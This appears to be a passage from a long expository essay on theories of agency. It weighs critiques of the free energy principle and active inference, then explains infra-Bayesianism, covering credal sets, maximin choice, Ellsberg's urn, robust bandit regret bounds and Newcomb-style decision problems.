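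He notes that the architecture is unbeatable by the theory's standard because the two share the same mathematics. But other designs could also meet that standard and have properties that engineers want, such as control over where an agent's preferences come from. Accepting the theory is therefore no reason to stop studying other designs.

### Noether's theorem and pointless trivia

Steven Byrnes, who writes about the brain and AI safety, accepts the idea that the cortex predicts what it will sense and learns from its errors. That idea is a claim about the brain and could be false. In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, he objects to the principle as a grand theory, which he calls an unfalsifiable tautology. Anything that follows from it also follows from its premises, so he feels entitled never to think about it.

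Byrnes acknowledges that a tautology can be useful. Noether's theorem, which connects each symmetry in the laws of physics with a conserved quantity, is also true by mathematics alone. But a physicist who tries to do without it will end up proving it again, for example when showing that a molecule floating undisturbed in space keeps its angular momentum. Byrnes contrasts this with pointless mathematical trivia, which never comes up unless somebody mentions it. He considers the free energy principle to be like the trivia, because every claim he has seen about the brain's algorithms is easier to discuss without it.

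Byrnes supports this with the example of a thermostat. Supporters of active inference can say that it "predicts" a constant temperature and that the heater makes the prediction come true. Byrnes asks what happens if the switch is sticky, if the heater runs only when two thermostats both call for heat, or if it can turn on only once an hour. Anyone who thinks of the thermostat as a feedback system can work out the answers, and Byrnes doubts that talking about predictions helps. Describing the thermostat as predicting also hides how it differs from a weather-forecasting computer, which calculates what will happen later.

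One commenter objected that the same complaints would count against Hamiltonian mechanics, a very general way of writing the laws of motion. Byrnes replied that physicists can't easily avoid it, and that they don't use it to justify unsupported conclusions about particular things. Nobody says that stars burn hydrogen because of Hamiltonian mechanics, but papers on free energy say that organisms learn a model of their environment in order to minimise free energy. But the principle would also apply to an organism in a perfectly uniform environment, which would have nothing to learn.

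Leventov accepts the comparison with Noether's theorem and agrees that the principle is a tautology. He says it implies that even a rock "learns", since its temperature is an inference about the temperature outside. In *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, he argues that its generality makes it valuable, because nobody knows what architecture the first human-level AI will have and alignment researchers therefore need concepts that apply to any architecture. He also says that active inference contains reinforcement learning as a limiting case, but reinforcement learning contains active inference only if rewards can depend on beliefs.

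As an example of its usefulness, Leventov offers a 2022 experiment in which neurons in a dish appeared to learn the video game Pong, which he thinks would be hard to understand without active inference. A commenter found from the results that the neurons hit the ball about once per rally, with a paddle that seemed to cover nearly half the screen. Leventov replied that he had only skimmed the paper. The example does little to answer Byrnes.

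More importantly for containment, Leventov also concedes in the reply that he regards active inference as inspired by the free energy principle and not derived from it. In the version of the principle based on trajectories, the internal states encode beliefs about what is happening outside now, but an agent with goals needs beliefs about the future. Leventov thinks the literature "papers over" the step from one to the other. Millidge and colleagues found a similar gap in the formulas, where expected free energy is not the free energy of the future. If the step is missing, a proof that the principle covers every physical system wouldn't show that active inference does.

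Leventov considers another problem more serious. Active inference assumes that an agent can combine all its beliefs into one coherent probability distribution, but real agents have limited memory and time, and may use contradictory models in different contexts. He calls this problem intrinsic contextuality and says that it has already "doomed" active inference as a general theory of agency, though the theory may remain useful, as Newton's mechanics has. In *Refinement of active inference agency ontology*, he says that no framework for agency is foundational. He would judge each by how well it helps people with tasks such as control, interpretability and coordination.

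### Describing agents and advising them

Even a flawless derivation would give only a description of every agent. The farmer with the barley can use expected utility theory because she knows what each outcome is worth to her before she decides. Someone who inferred her preferences from the long-run distribution of her behaviour would have to watch her for many harvests, and would conclude that she prefers whatever usually happens, even if she always waits too long and loses the crop.

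The same difficulty affects any ranking of agents. For example, a learning theorist can't use regret to compare agents if the reward only summarises what each agent did. Leventov proposes measuring competence by how well an agent minimises its variational free energy. But he notes that a system in thermal equilibrium with its surroundings minimises it automatically, so a rock at air temperature would count as perfectly competent.

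He could answer that agents sometimes fail to minimise free energy, and he gives the example of one that keeps outdated beliefs because changing them would take too much energy. One could then use the theory to rank agents and criticise their choices. But it would no longer be true that whatever an agent does minimises free energy, and one would need a standard independent of the agent's behaviour for what it should have expected or wanted.

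*A Matter of Time* (2026), which proposes its own general theory of agency, uses Markov blankets and active inference only to redescribe systems it has already identified as agents on other grounds. It rejects the idea that anything with a blanket is an agent. Friston and colleagues say that the free energy principle is "just a theoretical exercise" on its own. In their view, it becomes of practical interest when an engineer writes down a model of the states a system should end up in and builds the system to reach them. Any advice about what to do then comes from the engineer's model.

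## Infra-Bayesianism and ordinary Bayesian agents

In infra-Bayesianism, an agent's belief is a set of probability distributions, and an ordinary Bayesian agent is one whose set has a single member. This embedding can be stated in one line and preserves every choice exactly, whereas active inference recovers expected utility maximisation only as a limiting case. Kosoy and Appel replaced the single distribution with a set to deal with nonrealizable problems, not to make the theory more general.

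### When every hypothesis is wrong

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses about its environment, gives each a prior probability and updates by Bayes' rule. If the true environment is on the list with a prior above zero, the learner's predictions about what will happen under the policy it follows eventually become accurate. This isn't guaranteed in a nonrealizable problem, where the true environment isn't on the list.

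Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) illustrates the failure with a coin. An agent assumes that the coin has some fixed bias and that all biases are equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, it gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) on the next toss. If heads and tails alternate, this probability settles at 1/2, which is wrong but is the best approximation the agent has. If the coin instead produces 1 head, then 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on, the agent does worse. After the four heads, it has seen 5 heads in 7 tosses and gives heads a probability of 0.67, just before eight tails. After those, it gives tails a probability of 0.65, just before sixteen heads. These mistakes continue forever, each lasting longer than the one before.

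A designer could add a hypothesis about doubling runs, but there will always be other patterns. Gelb argues that an agent can't specify a hypothesis more complex than itself, so it can't have an exact model of a world that contains it. A commenter on her post objected that a learner can sometimes identify a rule it couldn't compute. Suppose a rule assigns a number to every network of points, and the learner knows that this number is the size of either the largest group in which every two points are linked or the largest group in which no two are. Both sizes are very hard to compute for large networks. But if the learner can choose the network, it can ask about one in which all n points are linked to each other. The answer will be n if the rule measures linked groups and 1 if it measures unlinked ones.

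The reply in the discussion was that such cases are contrived, because nobody is likely to find a class of hypotheses that people can write down, that an agent can feasibly learn, and that includes an exact description of the universe. This is a practical judgement, not a theorem, but it seems hard to dispute for an agent acting in the physical world.

In an interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Kosoy described an endless sequence of bits in which half the positions follow a simple rule, such as every even bit being zero, and the rest may follow no rule that a computer could work out. Each of a Bayesian agent's hypotheses must also include probabilities for the odd bits, and all of these may be wrong. An infra-Bayesian agent can have the hypothesis that the even bits are zero, which is correct but incomplete. It represents this hypothesis by the set of all probability distributions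 in which the even bits are certain to be zero.

### The worst case over a set

A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means that it contains every mixture of its members, and "closed" means that it contains its boundary. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, explains that these conditions lose no generality, because adding the mixtures and the boundary to a set never changes the worst case.

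The value of an action a to an agent with the credal set K is its worst expected utility over the set:

V_K(a) = min_{p ∈ K} Σ_x p(x) U(a, x).

Under the maximin rule, the agent picks the action or policy with the highest worst-case expected value. For the barley farmer, harvesting today is worth 60 whatever the weather. If she knows only that the chance of hail is between 0.1 and 0.5, waiting has a value of 50, so she harvests. If she can narrow the range to between 0.1 and 0.3, waiting has a value of 70, so she waits.

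The embedding of Bayesian agents sends each distribution p to the set {p}. If the farmer is sure that the chance of hail is 0.2, the minimum is over a single number, so waiting is worth 80, as before. This explicit map preserves both values and choices for every utility function and every list of actions.

Gelb uses a betting game to argue that an agent that knows nothing about the odd bits shouldn't treat them as tosses of a fair coin. Bob considers two yes-or-no questions, and thinks that each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, independently of the other. Omega, who is very good at predicting both the answers and Bob's bets, will ask him one of the questions. Bob wins $1.10 if he bets correctly and loses $1 if he doesn't, so a bet seems to be worth 5 cents on average. But if Bob would get either question wrong, Omega asks him one that he would get wrong. Bob would get both right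 only a quarter of the time, so on average he loses 0.75 × $1 − 0.25 × $1.10, or about 48 cents.

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, agrees with Bob about the answers, but her credal set includes every way Omega might choose the question. In the worst case any bet loses money, so she refuses to play. Bob could also refuse if he believed the question depended on how he was going to answer. Gelb finds it odd that Bob would have to make this causal assumption.

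### Ellsberg's urn

The containment is strict, which means that some infra-Bayesian agents make choices that no Bayesian agent would. The standard example comes from Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, each of which is black or yellow, in an unknown proportion. Somebody draws a ball at random. Each bet pays a prize with a utility of 1 if it wins and 0 if it doesn't, so its expected utility is its chance of winning:

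| Bet | Chance of winning | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | between 0 and 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

An agent with this credal set prefers a bet on red to a bet on black, and a bet on black or yellow to a bet on red or yellow. Many people have the same preferences. A Bayesian with a single prior can't have both, because the first requires red to be more probable than black, and the second requires black to be more probable than red, since yellow wins either of the second pair of bets.

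Kosoy works through a version with two urns and a prize of $100. The first urn has 50 red and 50 black balls, and the second has 100 balls in an unknown mixture. Whatever a Bayesian believes about the second urn, the prices she would pay for a bet on red and a bet on black must add up to $100. An agent who puts the chance of red between 0.4 and 0.6 would pay at most $40 for each bet.

Maximin also rules out some preferences, so infra-Bayesianism isn't empty, unlike a reward for following the policy. No credal set could make an agent prefer a bet on black to a bet on black or yellow, because the second bet wins whenever the first does. If every distribution in the set respects the known number of red balls, the theory also can't describe someone who likes unknown odds and so prefers a bet on black to one on red, and a bet on red or yellow to one on black or yellow.

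### Keeping to a plan

An agent that learns has to update its credal set. The obvious method is to apply Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set, but Kosoy told AXRP that this makes agents abandon their own plans. For example, suppose a bettor on Ellsberg's urn wins the prize outright if the ball is yellow. If it isn't, she is told so and then bets on red or black.

Before the draw, planning to bet on black amounts to betting on black or yellow, which is worth 2/3. Planning to bet on red amounts to betting on red or yellow, which is worth 1/3. She plans to bet on black. Then she learns that the ball isn't yellow and applies Bayes' rule to each distribution. The chance of red is now between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of black is between 0 and 2/3. The worst case is 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so she switches to red.

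Her original plan was a hedge, because if the urn has few black balls, it has many yellow ones, and she would probably have won already. If she updates naively on learning that the ball isn't yellow, she no longer takes this into account.

Kosoy and Appel repair this with a more general object, the infradistribution. Each of its members is a probability distribution μ multiplied by a scale λ, with a constant b. A member values a payoff f at λE_μ[f] + b, and the agent again takes the lowest value over the set. A credal set is the special case in which λ is 1 and b is 0 for every member. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give the update rule. After an observation L, the agent deletes the outcomes that L rules out from each distribution, and adds to b what it would have earned in them:

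(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g)),

where g is the payoff in the outcomes that didn't happen. It then rescales the whole set so that a certain payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a certain payoff of 1 is worth 1.

For the bettor, let q be the probability of black, so yellow has probability 2/3 − q. Yellow would have paid 1, so b becomes 2/3 − q. Betting on black is worth q + (2/3 − q) = 2/3, whatever q is. Betting on red is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − q) = 1 − q, which is 1/3 in the worst case. No rescaling is needed, and she keeps to her plan.

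If a yellow ball paid nothing, b would stay at 0 and she would choose red both before and after the announcement. Her best choice after learning that the ball isn't yellow therefore depends on what would have happened if it had been. Kosoy confirms that this holds in general, and that the update can depend on the agent's utility function and on its policy in situations that never arose. A Bayesian update doesn't depend on any of these. With only one distribution, b is the same for every remaining option, so it can't affect the choice, and rescaling the rest gives the usual Bayesian posterior. The embedding therefore preserves learning from observations as well as single decisions.

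One can also define infradistributions without sets. A probability distribution assigns an expected value to every payoff, and this value is a linear function of the payoff. Kosoy and Appel only require the function to be monotone and concave. Kosoy finds this definition more elegant, and it also makes clear that probability distributions are a special case of infradistributions, because every linear function is concave.

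### The least favourable prior

Bayesian agents can imitate infra-Bayesian ones in one respect. Suppose the bettor has to choose between black and yellow. Each bet is worth 0 in the worst case, but if she tosses a fair coin to decide, she wins with probability q/2 + (2/3 − q)/2 = 1/3 whatever the urn contains. A Bayesian never gains by tossing a coin, since a mixture of two actions can't have a higher expected utility than the better of them.

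Kosoy points out that an agent with a credal set is, mathematically, playing a zero-sum game against an opponent who picks the distribution. If the agent has finitely many options and may randomise among them, the minimax theorem applies:

max_x min_{p ∈ K} U(x, p) = min_{p ∈ K} max_x U(x, p).

Here x is a random choice among the options and U(x, p) is its expected utility under p. A distribution p* that achieves the minimum on the right is called a least favourable prior. The maximin choice also maximises expected utility under p*, so for any one problem, the infra-Bayesian's policy is optimal for some Bayesian agent.

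An infra-Bayesian agent's policy may not be the only one that is optimal under the least favourable prior. When the bettor has to choose between black and yellow, this prior gives each colour a probability of 1/3. A Bayesian with this prior is indifferent between betting on black, betting on yellow and tossing a coin to decide, so the prior gives no reason to prefer the coin toss.

More importantly, the prior a Bayesian would need to imitate the bettor depends on the payoffs. Suppose she can choose between a prize of 1 for red and a prize of 2 for black. Black is still worth 0 in the worst case, so she takes red. A Bayesian would agree only if black had a probability of at most 1/6. If the second bet is instead a prize of 2 for yellow, she takes red again, and a Bayesian would agree only if yellow had a probability of at most 1/6. But black and yellow together have a probability of 2/3, so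 the Bayesian would need a different prior for each problem, although the urn is the same. Since beliefs are supposed to be about the urn, these priors reproduce her choices without representing her beliefs.

### Learning which set is right

Credal sets and the maximin rule are older than infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) acknowledge in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that Isaac Levi introduced the term "credal set" and that Peter Walley built a general theory of imprecise probability on such sets. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived the maximin rule from conditions on preferences in 1989. Kosoy said on the AXRP podcast that she had only vaguely heard of imprecise probability when she had the idea for infra-Bayesianism, and that the main novelty of her work with Appel is the connection to reinforcement learning. Walley's theory and Gilboa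 and Schmeidler's already contained ordinary Bayesian decisions. Infra-Bayesianism adds proofs that an agent can learn which credal sets describe its environment, and bounds on how much reward the agent loses while learning.

The simplest setting for these proofs is a bandit, which theorists named after the slot machine. In each round the agent picks one of several "arms", sees an outcome and gets a reward. In an ordinary bandit each arm has a fixed, unknown distribution of rewards. In Kosoy's version each arm has a fixed, unknown credal set, and an adversary who knows everything that has happened so far picks any distribution from it. A hypothesis h assigns a credal set h(x) to every arm x. The agent's regret after T rounds is

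T × max_x min_{P ∈ h(x)} E_P[reward] − (expected total reward),

where h is the true hypothesis. If every credal set has one member, this is ordinary regret.

Kosoy illustrates the setting with a city that adjusts its traffic lights every day. Residents of one neighbourhood make a fixed average number of leisure trips, but whether they drive to the beach or the cinema depends on the weather, the films and the traffic lights. The city doesn't know the average but can learn it. It aims for settings that keep waiting times short however the trips split between beach and cinema, without trying to predict the split. Ordinary bandit theory doesn't cover this case, because the outcomes don't follow a fixed distribution.

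Her algorithm is optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic within each hypothesis. It finds the hypothesis with the highest guaranteed reward among those it hasn't ruled out, and plays the best arm for that hypothesis until it can rule out others from the average outcome. She proves that its regret grows roughly as √T for a large class of problems, so regret per round goes to zero and the agent eventually earns at least what it could have guaranteed if it had known the credal sets from the start.

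The theorem's guarantee requires each hypothesis to be a credal set defined by equations about average outcomes, such as "Beach trips and cinema trips add up to 0.7 on average". If inequalities are allowed, such as "They add up to at least 0.7", learning can be almost impossible. Kosoy constructs a D-dimensional family of hypotheses for which regret must grow at least as fast as T^((D−3)/(D−1)). With 21 dimensions that is T^0.9, so a thousand times as many rounds would reduce the regret per round by only about half.

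*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) largely explains which classes an agent can learn. It defines a coefficient that measures how much reward an agent may have to give up because of hypotheses that it can't yet tell apart using its observations. If the coefficient shrinks quickly enough as the observations become more precise, and the agent can estimate the outcomes well enough, then its regret grows more slowly than T. If the coefficient shrinks too slowly, no algorithm can achieve a regret of T^p for any p below 1.

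The algorithm estimates the outcomes with an imaginary prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who makes money if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecast is far from every distribution in the hypothesis's credal set. Another bettor makes money when the market is too optimistic about rewards. The algorithm sets the prices so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. Since no bettor can keep winning forever in such a market, the forecasts can't stay far from a true hypothesis for long.

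They apply the theory to robust MDPs, in which the agent knows only a set of possible distributions for the next state. The best earlier bound on regret grew as T^(2/3), where T is the number of episodes, and theirs grows roughly as √T. For a million episodes, ignoring other factors, that is 1,000 instead of 10,000. But their algorithm isn't computationally efficient. Kosoy and Pathak made progress on this in October 2026 with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time and has a regret of roughly √T. It requires the rewards to be linear, the arms and the outcomes to each form a ball, and the hypotheses to be linear equations. They also prove that several small generalisations of this problem are NP-hard.

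These papers also show that a general theory can contain a special one exactly and still give a weaker guarantee for it. Linear bandits, in which the average reward is a linear function of an arm's features, are a special case of Kosoy's setting. Her general bound grew with the square of the number of features, whereas specialists had already proved a bound that grows in proportion to that number. Appel and Kosoy's bound removed this difference.

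Any algorithm for robust linear bandits also works for ordinary ones, with the same regret. It is known that no algorithm for ordinary linear bandits can have regret that grows more slowly than √T, where T is the number of rounds, so Kosoy and Pathak can apply this result to robust bandits without a new proof. Learning to play an unknown zero-sum game is another special case of robust linear bandits. Kosoy uses the general theory to show that regret grows only as log T if the possible games are different enough from one another, which improves on the bound of about √T for an earlier algorithm for such games.

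### Experiments with traps

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It handles small problems in which the state doesn't change, and stores an infradistribution by its corner points, as one can store a polygon by its corners. They first checked whether it includes the ordinary Bayesian agent as a special case. They gave both agents the same hypotheses and random numbers in four ordinary two-armed bandits, with no ambiguity for the infra-Bayesian agent to be pessimistic about, and the results were identical.

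In the next test, an unknown mechanism sets each arm's chance of a reward each round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees it at least 0.4 per round on average. At worst, it earns 0.3 per round less than the better arm would. The Bayesian agents in this test were each certain of one extreme combination of chances. The one certain of the combination most favourable to arm 1 always pulls that arm, and may earn as much as 0.5 per round less than it could have. But a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also pull arm 2, as Aryal and colleagues say, so the test shows the danger of using a bad prior more than the danger of using a prior at all.

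Their main experiment adds a trap. One arm pays 1 point with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better arm also has a small chance of costing 1,000 points. The reported regrets fit a chance of 1% per pull and 100 rounds. The Bayesian agents have a prior probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent has the same beliefs about the arms, but gives no probability to the world being risky and considers the worse of the two possibilities. The results for agents that always choose the action they currently think best were:

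| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The Bayesian agent with an accurate prior did just as well as the infra-Bayesian agent when most worlds were risky, and much better when most were safe. In the safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the poorer arm almost every time and earned about 30 points instead of a possible 70 or so. The infra-Bayesian agent did better only when the Bayesian agent assigned a 1% probability to a risky world and the true probability was 99%. Thompson sampling, a standard way for a Bayesian agent to explore, barely helped the agent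 with the wrong prior, which still had a median regret of 595.2.

A less extreme prior would probably have been enough. If r is the probability of a risky world, the better arm is worth about 0.7 − 10r per pull and the other arm 0.3, so a Bayesian who knew which arm was which would avoid the trap whenever r was above 4%. This illustrates the minimax theorem, which implies that a cautious enough prior can reproduce the infra-Bayesian agent's behaviour in one particular problem. The advantage of the credal set is that the designer doesn't have to work out which priors are cautious enough.

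Aryal and colleagues also concede that their agent's regret bounds are still linear, which means its losses can keep growing in proportion to the number of rounds. These experiments therefore do not yet demonstrate the learning guarantees that distinguish infra-Bayesianism from the older theory.

### Caution about what can't be learned

The safe worlds illustrate the most common objection to maximin, that an agent that always plans for the worst will miss nearly every opportunity. For example, a farmer shouldn't refuse to sow just because a meteor could hit the farm tomorrow. *Knightian uncertainty*, an essay that rejects the maximin rule, adds that the rule isn't consistently careful. It describes an agent called Perry that assumes it will get the worse of two boxes, but accepts a gamble in that box that loses $1,000 with 99% probability, because the gamble has a higher expected value than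 the alternative. The essay concludes that Perry is too defensive about one kind of uncertainty and as reckless as any Bayesian about the other.

Kosoy's answer to the charge of excessive caution, as she explained the theory to AXRP, is that the agent has many hypotheses and an ordinary prior over them. It assumes the worst only within each one. With prior weights w_i and credal sets K_i, the value of a policy π is

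V(π) = Σ_i w_i min_{p ∈ K_i} E_p[U(π)].

Suppose the agent may bet $1 at even odds that the next odd-numbered bit in a sequence is a 1, up to 1,000 times. Under one hypothesis, the odd-numbered bits can be anything. Under another, each is a 1 with probability at least 0.6, whatever came before. If the agent put both hypotheses into one credal set, it would never bet, because in the worst case it would lose.

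If it instead gives each hypothesis a prior weight of 1/2, it can consider the policy of betting every time until it is $10 down. If the odd bits can be anything, this policy loses at most $10. If they are mostly ones, the agent has less than a 2% chance of ever falling $10 down, and it wins at least $196 on average. The policy is worth about $93, so the agent bets. It stays cautious only about what it cannot learn. Appel and Kosoy make the same point about regret. An algorithm with low regret for every hypothesis in a class earns, on average, at least about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees, even if other true hypotheses guarantee much less.

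This reply is good if the designer has included a hypothesis that is both informative and true, and if the agent can test it without unacceptable losses. In the trap experiment, the agent had no separate hypothesis that the world was safe, and testing whether it was safe would have risked 1,000 points. Someone has to decide which possibilities get prior weights and which are grouped into one credal set, because the maximin rule doesn't determine this.

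The reply also does not help with Perry's gamble. Because the embedding is exact, an infra-Bayesian agent that knows the probabilities maximises expected utility, so it will accept a 99% chance of losing $1,000 if the remaining 1% pays enough. As with the paraglider, a designer who wants the agent to be careful about known risks has to build that caution into the utility function.

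## Infra-Bayesianism, decision theory and agents inside their world

Kosoy also claims that infra-Bayesianism does much more than contain ordinary Bayesian agents. She said on AXRP that self-reference, where an agent has to reason about itself or something that predicts it, is a special case of nonrealizability. She added that the framework "basically solves all the paradoxes" about predictors in decision theory, or at least a very large class of them. Elsewhere she has argued that it leads to the solution of the anthropic trilemma, a puzzle about what people should expect to experience if somebody can copy them.

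### Predicting a predictor

Kosoy argues that an agent can't have a perfect model of itself, since it could consult the model and do the opposite. She also gives a version of Gelb's argument about complexity, in which every hypothesis must take less computing time than the agent does. If something in the environment can predict the agent, then the agent can't predict that thing, so the true environment isn't among its hypotheses.

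People sometimes give a looser version of this argument, in which an agent's model of itself would have to be as big as the agent. A commenter on *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation*, an introduction to the theory on LessWrong, objected that some programs contain a complete description of themselves, and that a compressed description can be much smaller than the thing it describes. That is a good objection to the argument from size, but it doesn't affect the argument from computing time, because a program that contains its own source code generally still has to run it to compute what it will do.

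But self-reference doesn't always make a problem nonrealizable. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* mentions a construction by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein for agents that reason about each other using "reflective oracles". It works only if all the agents use the same oracle, which in effect requires somebody to coordinate their designs. Kosoy's reduction is therefore an informal argument that holds for most agents one could build, and it only classifies the problem of self-reference. It takes further work to show that agents using credal sets make good decisions when facing predictors.

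### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a transparent box containing $1,000. Omega, the predictor from Gelb's betting game, has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

Causal decision theory considers only what an action causes. It recommends taking both boxes, because that adds $1,000 whatever the closed box contains. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because that action goes with the best results on average.

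An infra-Bayesian agent doesn't know what Omega predicted, so it has one hypothesis for each prediction and considers the worse of the two. If one fills in the actual payoffs, this gives the wrong answer. Taking one box could leave the agent with nothing and taking both guarantees $1,000, so the agent takes both. Kosoy and Appel therefore give the agent an unlimited reward whenever its choice contradicts the prediction:

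| | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted two boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | unlimited | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | unlimited | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The worst case is now always one in which Omega was right, so the agent takes one box.

One can object that this builds the answer into the setup, because the unlimited rewards only make the agent ignore two of the four cases, which a theorist could simply exclude. The agent would also make the same choice if one assumed the best case and attached an unlimited penalty to wrong predictions. A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* noticed that the procedure looks just like evidential decision theory with no probability on Omega being wrong. The person who replied conceded this for Newcomb's problem but not for other problems.

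Kosoy has answered that newer versions of the theory don't need infinite rewards, because the probability of a contradictory course of events disappears. She considers it more important that causal and evidential decision theory both assume an agent that already knows how its world works. She wants an agent that can learn this by playing repeatedly.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can fail at this. Suppose the closed box may contain $10, the transparent one contains $1, and Omega knows how often the agent takes one box but not what it will do each time. A learner takes only the closed box 99% of the time and tries both 1% of the time. Omega fills the closed box in 99% of rounds, so taking only the closed box earns $9.90 on average and taking both earns $10.90. The learner starts taking both more often, Omega fills the box less often, and the learner ends up with about $1 per round. In *Reinforcement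 Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues prove that learners of this kind can't converge to a policy unless it is ratifiable, meaning it chooses only actions that are optimal given the policy itself. Always taking one box isn't ratifiable here. If Omega could foresee each action, the learner would have no trouble, because taking both would never earn more than $1.

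Aryal and colleagues tested their infra-Bayesian agent on this game with an imperfect predictor. If the agent takes one box with probability p and the predictor has accuracy q, the average reward is

10 × [p(2q − 1) + 1 − q] + (1 − p).

This rises with p if q is above 0.55 and falls if q is below 0.55. The agent took one box in the first case and both in the second, which is optimal. But the experiment doesn't test learning, since the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start. Any agent that chose p to maximise this formula would do equally well, whether or not it used credal sets.

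### Updateless decision theory

Under updateless decision theory, an agent follows the policy it would have judged best on average before it learned anything. Its supporters developed the theory for games with predictors in which the usual theories fail. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. A policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average, and refusing is worth nothing. An agent that follows causal or evidential decision theory refuses, because once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses money.

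In another game, XOR blackmail, a house has a 1% chance of termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites and can predict the owner sends a letter asking for $1,000 in exactly two cases: if there are no termites and the owner will pay, or if there are termites and the owner won't. Evidential decision theory recommends paying because owners who pay after getting the letter don't have termites, even though paying doesn't get rid of termites. An owner who would pay loses $10,990 on average, compared with $10,000 for one who would refuse.

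*Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) gives a general method for translating such games. The model's state records a policy that Omega might have predicted and the observations so far. At the start of each round, any predicted policy is possible. If the agent's action fits the predicted policy, the next observation follows the rules of the game; otherwise, the probability of that course of events drops to zero. The agent gives every outcome a loss between 0 and 1 and minimises its average loss under the worst prediction. A course of events with zero probability adds no loss, so a prediction the agent might contradict is usually not the worst one.

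In counterfactual mugging, winning $10,000 has a loss of 0, getting nothing has a loss of about 0.99, and paying $100 has a loss of 1. If the agent pays and Omega predicts this correctly, the average loss is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. If Omega wrongly predicts a refusal, paying on heads contradicts the prediction, so only tails counts and the loss is 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495. The agent uses the worse of these two losses, so paying has a loss of 0.5. Refusing has a loss of 0.99, so the agent pays.

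The recipe fails for one version of Newcomb's problem. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and Omega puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if it predicts that the agent would take that box alone on seeing it full. An agent that would do so gets the $1,000,000. But the infra-Bayesian agent also has to consider the prediction that it would take both boxes on seeing the second one full. Under that prediction the second box is empty, so the agent never gets the chance to prove Omega wrong. The best it can do in this worst case is take both boxes for $1,000, and it is indifferent about what it would do on seeing a full box.

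If Omega instead leaves the second box empty only when it predicts that the agent would take both on seeing it empty, the agent can refute the prediction by taking just the empty box. The results for all these games are:

| Game | Best policy | Infra-Bayesian agent |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take one box | The same |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | The same |
| Counterfactual mugging | Pay | The same |
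| Transparent boxes, Omega considers what the agent does with an empty box | Take one if it is empty, both if it is full | The same |
| Transparent boxes, Omega considers what the agent does with a full box | Take one if it is full | Takes both if it is empty, indifferent if it is full |
| The same, but Omega sometimes fills the box by mistake | Take one if it is full | The same after enough rounds |

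Omega's mistakes help because they expose false predictions. Suppose Omega fills the box by mistake 1% of the time. If wrong predictions give unlimited reward, any chance of exposure is enough. In the version where probability disappears, 99% of it remains after one round of a false prediction, so one round isn't enough. After 500 such rounds less than 1% remains, and in a long enough game the agent learns to take only the full box.

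*Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* states a theorem that the recipe works for games that satisfy pseudocausality, which roughly means that every bad policy differs from the best one in some situation that can arise under the bad policy. For such games, as the agent gives more weight to later rounds, the lowest loss it can guarantee in the model approaches the lowest loss possible in the game. In this limit, policies that are optimal for the model are also optimal for the game.

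The theorem shows, with an explicit map, a stated condition and a limit, that infra-Bayesianism and updateless decision theory give the same best policy in one class of games. It doesn't embed updateless decision theory as a whole. Kosoy says that nobody had fully formalised that theory before infra-Bayesianism, and one can't prove that a framework contains a theory without a definition of that theory.

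Kosoy leans towards not expecting agents to succeed outside this class. An agent has to drop a hypothesis when it sees something the hypothesis rules out, or it can't learn. Under updateless decision theory, the agent would instead continue with the policy that was best under the discarded hypothesis. A critic replied that a good learner should find a way to solve such games anyway, but Kosoy suspects that this is provably impossible. Every decision theory needs some condition of fairness, since one can always invent a game that punishes whoever follows a particular theory. But the game with transparent boxes rewards the agent for what it would do, whatever reasoning leads it there, so it is hard to call it unfair on those grounds.

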